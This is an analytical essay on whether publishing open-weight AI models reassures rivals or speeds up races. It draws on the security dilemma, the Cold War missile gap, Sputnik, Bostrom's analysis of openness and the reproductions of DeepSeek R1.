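# Open release of AI models as a way for rivals to see each other's capabilities

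## Open-weight models and the security dilemma

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's help because the company had published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds to an input. CAISI loaded the weights onto cloud processors and ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) rated V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with American models only two months old.

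One state had tested another country's model on its own machines and found it weaker than its developer reported. Observers disagree about whether such tests calm a technological race or speed it up. The answer depends partly on what a release contains and partly on the security dilemma, an older problem in international politics in which states that want only to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race.

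### What a developer publishes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer usually also publishes a technical report, which describes the model's design and gives its scores on standard tests, and a licence, which sets out what users may do with the model. CAISI used DeepSeek's report as well as the weights. It reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly, and compared DeepSeek's other results with its own.

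Licences for open models vary, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a loosening of terms. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released its R1 model under the MIT License, which allows broad use, modification and redistribution. Such terms matter mainly to rivals that want to build products on a model, rather than only learn what it can do.

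Most releases leave out the training data, the full training code and any detailed record of the computing power used. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. He treats the difference as one of degree, since the chipmaker Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, James Landay, a director of the institute, calls the usual practice "open distribution" because users still cannot see how the developer built the model.

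Developers sometimes disclose how much computing power they used. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 Nvidia processors for roughly two months. That figure is useful to a competitor, but it is far from a full record of what the company tried first.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers use it over the internet, and the developer decides who may use it and at what price. Outsiders can still test it, and CAISI's comparison included closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer can alter the model or cut off access, whereas nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. Developers also keep some models entirely to themselves, and outsiders cannot test those. "Frontier" can therefore mean either the best models that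 the public can use or the best that exist, and comparisons between rivals nearly always concern models that the public can use.

### Who releases openly in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed models American. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts an American model, Meta's Llama 2 from mid-2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier, and many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama. By December 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

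Amazon (2026) published a comparison of current models when it released its own open model, Ergo, on 1 December. The main entries show how the field divides:

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | Closed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | Open |
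| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Open |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | Open |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | Open |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | Open |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | United States | Open |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported on 3 December that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323. These scores put Kimi about three months and Ergo about six months behind the best models on sale. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and other methods give different lags.

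Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are the clearest exceptions to the national pattern. Mistral previewed Large 4 for about three weeks so that developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities could test it, then published the weights in late October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, presented the model as a European attempt to compete with the leading Chinese developers.

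Developers give commercial or national reasons for releasing models openly. Amazon cites customers who want to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Mistral sells "sovereign AI", meaning systems that an organisation can own and control. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese laboratories see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad. The AI action plans of China and the United States also both call for open models, according to a RAND paper that treats such models as a source of soft power. On these accounts, any effect of open release on a rival's fears is incidental.

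### The security dilemma

John Herz described the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In his account, groups that live side by side with no authority above them fear attack or domination, so each gathers power. That power makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition goes on, even if none of them is an aggressor.

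The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the security dilemma its standard form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma exists when many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and stop their trade, whatever the British intended.

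Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as a conflict that feeds itself, as happens when each side's precautions provoke further precautions from the other. Jervis modelled such spirals in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and his later article describes a misreading that drives them. A state arms to protect itself and assumes that everyone can see this is why. When a neighbour arms in reply, the state takes this as proof of hostility, because it thinks a peaceful neighbour would have had nothing to fear. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson made nearly this argument to the Senate in 1949, when he suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. Rational states can enter a spiral too, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's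 model.

Jervis explains the rational part with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter most prefers that both stay, followed by leaving while the other stays, both leaving, and staying while the other leaves. If these outcomes have the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the other hunter stays with probability *p*, then staying is worth 4*p* on average and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A hunter should therefore stay only if *p* is above two thirds.

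If being abandoned means starving, the payoff of 0 becomes −10, and a hunter should stay only if *p* is above 12/13, or about 92%. Both hunters still want the stag most, but a modest doubt is enough to send both after rabbits. This is why Jervis holds that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the order of the top two outcomes is reversed, so each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In a single round, defecting is therefore the better choice no matter how much the players trust each other. Reassurance can help players cooperate in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma they need repeated dealings or a change in the rewards.

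Worst-case planning follows from the same fear. When Winston Churchill headed the British navy, he worried about warships that small countries were buying, because purchase, diplomacy or duress might one day turn those ships against Britain. "It is sport to them. It is death to us," he wrote. He focused on what the ships could do in the worst case and gave little weight to what their owners probably wanted. Such caution makes sense for a country that one defeat could ruin. But Jervis argues that planners who do not understand the dilemma think their preparations only cost money, and so overlook the alarm they cause. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian border shows how narrow this thinking can become. It considered what would happen if Britain built a line, Russia built one, or both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

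### Capabilities and intentions

A state can misjudge a rival's capabilities or its intentions, and the two errors have different remedies. In the stag hunt, a state's beliefs about intentions affect *p*, its estimate of the chance that the other side will cooperate. Its beliefs about capabilities mainly affect the payoffs, because a stronger rival can do more damage to a state that holds back.

Between the world wars, France and Britain watched the same Germany and disagreed mostly about its intentions. France saw it as more of a threat and, in the first years after 1918, kept the larger army. Britain hoped conciliation would lead Germany to support the existing order. Jervis points out that either attitude can go wrong. French severity may have fed German hostility in the 1920s, and the British later treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited.

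Inspection reveals a rival's capabilities. Jervis writes that it can ease the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same, because it relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers. Even perfect inspection, he adds, cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later. An open-weight release resembles an inspection that the developer volunteers for, except that the developer also chooses what to show. CAISI's tests measured how well V4 Pro writes software, but they could not reveal what DeepSeek or the Chinese government plans to do with its successor.

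The security dilemma applies imperfectly to firms. A firm that holds a model back for more safety work risks losing customers, staff and investors to a competitor that went ahead. This is a lesser threat than the invasion a state might fear, but it can be enough to make managers plan for the worst. Market shares do shift. Google's models led in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook them in August 2026, according to Mozilla. Firms also respond to each other's moves, as states do. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025, when capable free models were widely available, the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly.

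The comparison has two weak points. Firms in the same country are subject to its courts and regulators, so the anarchy Herz described exists only between firms in different countries, and even there imperfectly. The more serious problem is that a security dilemma assumes neither side wants the conflict, but firms do want to take each other's customers. The dilemma fits firms best on the narrower question of how fast to develop. Two firms might each prefer to spend another two months on testing if the other did the same, yet each might launch early for fear that the other won't wait.

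People who expect open release to calm rivalries over AI argue that a competitor with the model on its own machines can stop planning against the strongest system it can imagine. They say a leader that can measure its rivals' models instead of guessing can slow down if it finds it is safely ahead.

Their opponents answer that a release may show a leader that its rival is only a few months behind, which gives it more reason to hurry than if it had still believed the gap was years. They add that a release also shortens any lead by giving every competitor a working model to study and build on.

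## The case that open release calms rivals

The argument that open release reduces racing begins with worst-case planning: evidence that rules out the strongest possible rivals should leave a planner less to prepare for. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. AI capability is hard to count, so rivals are unsure of each other's strength.
2. Unsure rivals plan for the worst case.
3. A rival can test a downloadable model without trusting the company that made it.
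4. Testing gives a better estimate, and a better estimate lowers the worst case.
5. A state or firm that fears less from its rival races less.

If all five hold, open release slows the race. Few authors, if any, have defended the whole argument in print. Parts of it appear in work on arms control, international relations and AI policy, usually in support of some other conclusion.

### From counting to racing

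Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is stronger, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win. The three authors also consider existing assessments of AI capability imprecise and often wrong. Downloading a model removes the secrecy around it, but the tester still has only these imperfect tests, so testing may not settle who is stronger. For example, CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far V4 Pro trailed the American models differed by about six months.

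There is good evidence that governments plan for the worst, at least with nuclear weapons. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," and he applied the rule to a rival's intentions as well as its capabilities. According to a Department of Defense history, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, Pentagon planners used the high and low limits of the intelligence estimates to calculate how large a retaliatory force the country would need over the next five years. Under such a procedure, uncertainty directly raises spending, because a wider range of estimates has a higher upper limit.

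Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper give the clearest defence of the claim that rivals can test open models without trusting each other, in a June 2026 article for The Wire China. They argue that because the weights are public, researchers anywhere can inspect an open model, evaluate it and check whether it complies with a standard, whereas closed models would require "blind trust" or special infrastructure between the two countries. Both countries already do some of this checking. CAISI tests Chinese open models for unsafe behaviour, and a leading Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated fifteen open coding models for misuse and other risks.

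Loke and Casper use this to argue for joint US-Chinese governance of open models. They propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly and might later agree on shared standards and limits on dangerous capabilities. They expect friction, since Chinese policymakers value open AI partly because it weakens American chip controls, and either side might use safety standards against the other. But their claim is narrower than the reassurance argument. Inspectors can enforce a shared standard if they know whether a particular released model meets it. A worst-case planner would need to know that the rival has nothing much better in reserve, and testing one model shows only the minimum its maker can do. Loke and Casper do say that open models weaken the picture of a zero-sum race, but they base this on benefits spreading across borders, not on rivals getting better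 estimates of each other's strength.

Publishing weights also avoids a problem that has caused many arms control agreements to fail. As Katzke and Futerman (2025) explain in *The Manhattan Trap*, monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may expose secrets that a state needs for its security. A developer that releases a model has already accepted that exposure.

The last step, from less fear to less racing, depends on why the competitors race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. One of that case's four main assumptions is that some other actor is racing or soon will be. Without it, they write, there is no urgent need to race. An open model that turns out weaker than expected might therefore calm rivals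 somewhat, but it would be ambiguous evidence, because a mediocre model can come from a laboratory that isn't racing or from one that is racing with too few chips.

Whether reassurance works also depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the pro-racing view as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which reassurance alone does not help. They reject this picture of AI competition, and anyone who accepts the reassurance argument has to reject it too.

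### When better estimates lower the worst case

Some invented numbers show when testing calms a state and when it does the reverse. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 6 months behind, but is unsure, with a standard deviation of 6 months. If its uncertainty follows a normal distribution, there is a 5% chance that the rival is better than the expected gap minus 1.645 standard deviations. A planner who guards against everything short of that 5% has a worst case of

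6 − (1.645 × 6) = −3.9 months,

which means a rival nearly 4 months *ahead*. The rival now publishes its model. Tests confirm the gap of 6 months and cut the standard deviation to 2, so the worst case becomes

6 − (1.645 × 2) = 2.7 months,

a rival still almost 3 months behind. The best guess has not changed at all, yet the planner no longer has to prepare for being overtaken.

If the state had instead believed the gap was 18 months, with the same standard deviation of 6, its worst case would have been a rival 8.1 months behind. The same test result, 6 months with a standard deviation of 2, would lower that to 2.7 months. The state would know far more about the gap but have more to fear. The table also includes a state that had overestimated its rival and one that already had fairly good information.

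| Belief before the test | Worst case before | Worst case after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival level, deviation 6 | 9.9 months ahead | 2.7 months behind | Strong calm |
| Rival 6 months behind, deviation 6 | 3.9 months ahead | 2.7 months behind | Calm |
| Rival 8 months behind, deviation 2.5 | 3.9 months behind | 2.7 months behind | Mild alarm |
| Rival 18 months behind, deviation 6 | 8.1 months behind | 2.7 months behind | Alarm |

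Testing lowers the worst case only if the state had overestimated its lead by less than 1.645 times the fall in the standard deviation. When the deviation falls from 6 months to 2, that limit is 6.6 months, but when it falls from 2.5 to 2, the limit is about 0.8 months, so a small piece of bad news is enough to alarm the state.

The test will probably calm a state that judges its own uncertainty accurately. If such a state has a deviation of 6 months, its error will exceed the 6.6-month allowance in only about one case in eight. The odds are worse for complacent states, which are wrong more often than they expect. A planner who acts only on the best guess gains nothing from a narrower range, so the test calms that planner only if the rival had looked stronger than it was. The reassurance argument therefore depends on competitors having either overestimated their rival or been very uncertain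 about it.

The example also assumes that fear rises steadily with the rival's strength. A state that learns it is narrowly ahead may instead speed up to protect its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds both reactions in a formal model.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". It is probably the best-documented case of a state overestimating a rival and later discovering its mistake. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA essays and declassified records, Bird and Bird trace the mistake to Soviet secrecy and deception, poor intelligence, biased analysis and some real Soviet successes.

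It grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers at an air display over Moscow in July 1955, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. In the following year's National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. CIA economists then worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

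The agencies gave up the bomber forecast only after the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, according to an excerpt in the collection from the journalist Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*. In November they forecast that the Soviets would have up to 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan writes that the Air Force had in effect replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

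The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The missile he had worked well as a space rocket but was a clumsy weapon, because it needed enormous launch facilities and its fuel would not keep for long in the tanks. The Soviets deployed it at just one operational site.

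Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts who wrote the agency's own history of the affair, set the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960 beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
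| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The forecasts tended to suit each service's budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. By August 1960, forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 Soviet missiles, and even 200 was too many. The analysts warned in that year's *National Intelligence Estimate* that if either of the two larger projections was right, the Soviets could threaten American bomber bases from the start of 1961. McNamara, who inherited the dispute, later told the broadcaster WGBH that the Air Force had misread the data without meaning to mislead anyone, and that the episode illustrated "how little we knew about the Soviets at the time".

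The lack of evidence did surprisingly little to lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, although an American missile needed about twenty to be considered ready. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the already known test range. Intelligence officers in the bomber command responded that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Analysts had to prove a negative, as Bird and Bird put it, and that required photographs of every possible site.

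The photographs came from CORONA, a secret satellite programme. Its first successful camera flight, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was passing documents to the CIA and the British, described the missile gap as a hoax. But in June the agencies still estimated that there were 50 to 100 launchers, and individual agencies' estimates ranged from "a few" to 125. Soon afterwards, a memorandum in the State Department's records called 50 to 100 "probably too high".

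On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new *National Intelligence Estimate* with a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. They noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, revealed the new figure in the *Washington Post*.

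The first row of the worked example shows this pattern. The Americans had been both wrong and uncertain, and better information lowered both their best guess and their worst case. The top of their range fell from 125 launchers to 25, or to 50 by the Air Force's estimate.

The Americans learned the truth about Soviet missiles by spying, while Khrushchev publicly boasted of missiles he did not have. An open-weight release is also voluntary, but it is much harder to fake, because a company must have a model in order to upload it. Release therefore guards against bluffing, which was the main problem in the missile gap. It is a poor guard against concealment, since the company can still keep a better model back.

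Open release also has an advantage over a spy satellite because everyone can see the result. During the Cold War, secret evidence could calm a president without calming the people who were pressing him to build more weapons. President Eisenhower asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him confident enough to resist the new alarm about Soviet missiles. His critics in the Senate did not know about the U-2 flights. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, because nobody had told them that some agencies expected only 50.

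Interested parties can exaggerate a threat more easily when a rival's capabilities are hidden. One of the men who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas ICBM. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence and note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry. Anyone who doubts an alarming account of a Chinese open model can download the model and check.

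### What the United States built afterwards

The United States kept building weapons after learning that the Soviets had several hundred fewer launchers than forecast, so any calming effect of the correction is hard to see. McNamara told his audience that by September 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 41 submarines carrying another 656, and about 600 long-range bombers.

The build-up continued partly because the reassurance came late. After Sputnik the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by 1961 they had contractors, budgets and supporters in Congress. The build-up might also have been larger without the correction. According to Kaplan, high estimates of Soviet strength were the Air Force's main justification for building several thousand ICBMs, many more than the 1,000 Minutemen it eventually got. Bird and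 Bird credit the new estimate with giving officials their first sound basis in over seven years for deciding what to buy. But no one can say how many missiles the country would have built if the mistake had lasted, so the totals don't show whether the correction limited the build-up.

A bigger problem for the reassurance argument is that the correction applied to the present, while planners were buying weapons for the future. In their September estimate, the agencies cut their figure for the Soviet force to 10–25 launchers but predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred, and thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 new launchers a year from about 1963. A planner could accept the lower figure and still find a new worst case two years ahead. Similarly, a laboratory could test a rival's latest open model and then start to worry about the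 next one.

By McNamara's own standard, reassuring information about the Soviets could have only a limited effect on the forces he wanted. Those forces had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy Soviet society, "whatever the Soviet Union's intentions or actions". He thought the Soviets were probably not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but called the question in a sense irrelevant. Where he did favour restraint, it was because of how he expected the Soviets to react, which a more accurate count of their missiles would not have shown. In the Department of Defense's release of the speech, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he explains that the United States had waited to build missile defences because a heavy system would push the Soviets to add enough missiles to overwhelm it.

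The Soviets also kept building. In March 1963 American analysts judged that they were not trying to match the United States in numbers, but the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1963) also describes them as "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". By October they had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers, according to another estimate in the State Department's records. Most of that growth must have come from plans they already had, rather than from the exposure of their weakness two years earlier. The analysts had identified 18 Soviet missile complexes by October, and the Soviets had begun work on every one before December 1961, at most about ten weeks after the correction.

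The missile gap is good evidence that ignorance of a rival's capabilities increases alarm, and that better information can correct a false worst-case estimate. It is much weaker evidence that correcting the estimate slows an arms buildup.

### Einstein and the German bomb

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, were racing against a German programme they knew little about. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's preference for speed over safety partly to uncertainty about German progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project team found ignition very unlikely, but some members kept worrying until the first test was over.

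Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, and later regretted his part. Had he known that the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he said, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but they cite *Newsweek* from 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death, so he must have said it to someone else.

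Einstein's remark is about the decision to start a bomb programme, when fear of Germany was most persuasive and accurate information would have been most useful. Once a programme exists, information may come too late to matter. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended any possibility of a German bomb, but the Americans still tested theirs in July.

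## The case that open release shows rivals what to copy

People who think open release speeds up a race start from the fact that anyone who downloads an open-weight model to find out how good it is also gets the model itself. By contrast, a spy's report on how little the German bomb programme had achieved might have calmed the Americans, but it would not have helped them build a bomb.

Those who make this case argue that a leading developer's advantage consists largely of knowledge its competitors lack and a trained model that took months and a great deal of money to produce. Open release gives much of this to every competitor at once, including those that could never have produced it themselves. The competitors are then close behind the leader, which can no longer stop for safety work without risking its lead. Better estimates of each other's strength may calm developers for a while, but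 they soon learn from those estimates that everyone is close.

### Proof, method and copy

An open release helps rivals in three ways. It proves that a capability is possible, so they know that money spent pursuing it need not be wasted. It shows them the method, mostly through the technical report. It also gives them a working copy of the model, which they can run, modify and use to train their own models.

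A developer can show rivals that a capability is possible without giving them the method or the weights. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a closed model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed its use of large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept the weights and the details private. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well in January 2025, and DeepSeek released its weights and an account of its training. Rivals already knew from o1 that such a model was possible, so R1 mainly gave them the method and a copy of the model. The case against open release has to rest mostly on the release of methods and weights, because a company also shows what is possible when it sells a closed model.

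Open release gives rivals the model itself, whereas an arms inspector who counts a hundred missiles may learn some secrets but doesn't acquire a missile. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls software and knowledge of algorithms non-rival goods, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. After CAISI downloaded V4 Pro, DeepSeek still had the model, and anyone else who wanted it could download it too.

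A released model is most useful to competitors who are behind. A leader has little use for a weaker model, though it may learn a cheaper method from the accompanying report. The argument is therefore strongest when the publishing developer is at or near the front. In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the models themselves mainly help other developers who are behind.

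### Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch proved that a satellite was possible but revealed almost nothing about how to build one. Americans could track it and listen to its radio signal, but they had no rocket to examine and no drawings. Sputnik is therefore a good test of how a rival responds to proof that something is possible when it learns little else.

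Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States and the Soviet Union already knew about each other's satellite programmes, but that the Americans underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, and the American project, Vanguard, had run into delays. After Sputnik, he made the project urgent. An American launch failed in December, but in January 1958, about four months after Sputnik, the United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on an Army rocket rather than on Vanguard.

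Emery-Xu and colleagues call the United States a close second and treat its reaction as typical of a competitor that discovers it is only narrowly behind. The timing supports this view. Four months was too little time to develop a satellite and a launcher from nothing, so the Americans must already have had most of what they needed. Sputnik led them to give higher priority to using it.

The Americans also misread Sputnik. The launch corrected their underestimate of Soviet satellite work, but then encouraged the overestimate of Soviet missiles that became known as the missile gap. They could see that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not how few they had. Testers can examine an open-weight model much more closely than anyone could examine Sputnik, so rivals are less likely to overreact in this way to a model. But a rival that is close behind is just as likely to react to accurate news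 about a model as to accurate news about a satellite.

For contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues describe South Africa, which developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. It assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Its refusal to accept inspections made the United States suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival began a race, which they attribute to the secrecy. The comparison is loose, though, because the United States was months away from launching its own satellite in 1957, while none of South Africa's neighbours was close to building a bomb. Even if South Africa had tested a weapon publicly, it might have faced sanctions without starting a race.

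### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

Bostrom asked whether the world should want AI developers to be open, and gave a separate answer for each thing they might share. He called his conclusions tentative.

| What the developer shares | Effect on the race | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Tightens it | Useful in the near term, dangerous close to the creation of very advanced AI |
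| Data | Much like source code | Many data sets suit only one application, so they matter less for research |
| Safety techniques | Little, if they reveal nothing else | Clearly good |
| Capabilities and expected progress | May intensify it | Mixed, because outsiders can also plan and supervise better |
| Goals, values and governance | Eases it by building trust | Generally welcome |

Publishing science and source code makes a race closer because it reduces the differences between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the state of the art. Bostrom illustrates the effect of group size with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose an advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any particular idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a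 given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*) and *q*^*k*.

Some invented numbers show how much publication can matter. Suppose a small laboratory has a 20% chance of finding each idea in the time available. A laboratory with five times the staff then has a chance of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, for each idea. If the AI takes five ideas and both laboratories work in secret, their chances of finding all five are

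small: 0.20^5 = 0.03%, large: 0.67^5 = 13.7%.

The large laboratory is about 430 times as likely to succeed as the small one. If four of the five ideas are already public, the small laboratory's chance becomes 20% and the large one's 67%, so the large one is only about 3.4 times as likely to succeed. Publication improves both laboratories' chances but removes nearly all of the large one's advantage.

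The model leaves out computing power. Bostrom expects openness about algorithms to favour whoever already has money and political power when chips rather than ideas hold developers back. This matters for American and Chinese laboratories because they do not have equal access to chips.

His list has no separate entry for trained weights. They most resemble source code, but a competitor gains more from them. Someone who receives only an algorithm must still find the data and computing power to use it, whereas the developer has already used both to produce the weights. But a competitor that downloads the weights needs its own chips to train a successor.

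Bostrom worries about a tight race because some safety work may have to wait until the system exists. He imagines that designing and testing the controls takes six months after the AI is otherwise complete. A developer with a one-year lead could do that work and still finish six months ahead. With a three-month lead, it would finish three months behind a less careful rival. Kimi K3.1 Pro lags the best models on sale by roughly three months.

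A small lead also discourages safeguards that make a system perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead could use the safe one without losing its lead. As more developers approach the frontier, it becomes more likely that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree on restraint.

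He thought openness was riskier at some stages than at others. Ideas published long before very advanced AI would have spread by the time it arrived, so a developer would lose little by starting open and becoming closed later.

An open-weight release covers several rows of the table, since it always reveals capabilities, usually reveals some science and may include safety techniques. Someone who only wants rivals to stop guessing at each other's strength needs only capabilities to be disclosed. Bostrom similarly argues that planning benefits from openness about what an AI project can do and intends to do, but not from openness about its technical details. Even openness about capabilities may do harm, since he cites a race model in which it makes the race more dangerous.

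### What others took from R1

DeepSeek trained R1 to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the steps from DeepSeek's report. The company started from the base version of its V3 model and rewarded correct answers in the required format, without giving the model worked solutions to imitate. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but often wrote text that was hard to read. DeepSeek then prepared some examples to start from and trained R1 in four stages. It also described two approaches that had failed and why it abandoned them, which could save a competitor from trying them.

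DeepSeek did not publish its training data or the settings for each training stage, but other researchers filled in many of the gaps within months. By May 2025 there were enough reproductions for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which compares the teams' methods.

Some teams used the working copy of R1 to solve mathematics and coding problems, kept the solutions that passed a check, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the teams' results can be compared with its own. The scores below are for 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students.

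| Project | Training examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | about 17,000 | 63.3 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

Two teams matched DeepSeek's distilled model, and a third reached more than three quarters of its score with only a thousand examples. Some of these results may overstate how well the copies perform, because only Light-R1's team, among the outside teams in the table, reported proper checks that the training data contained no test questions.

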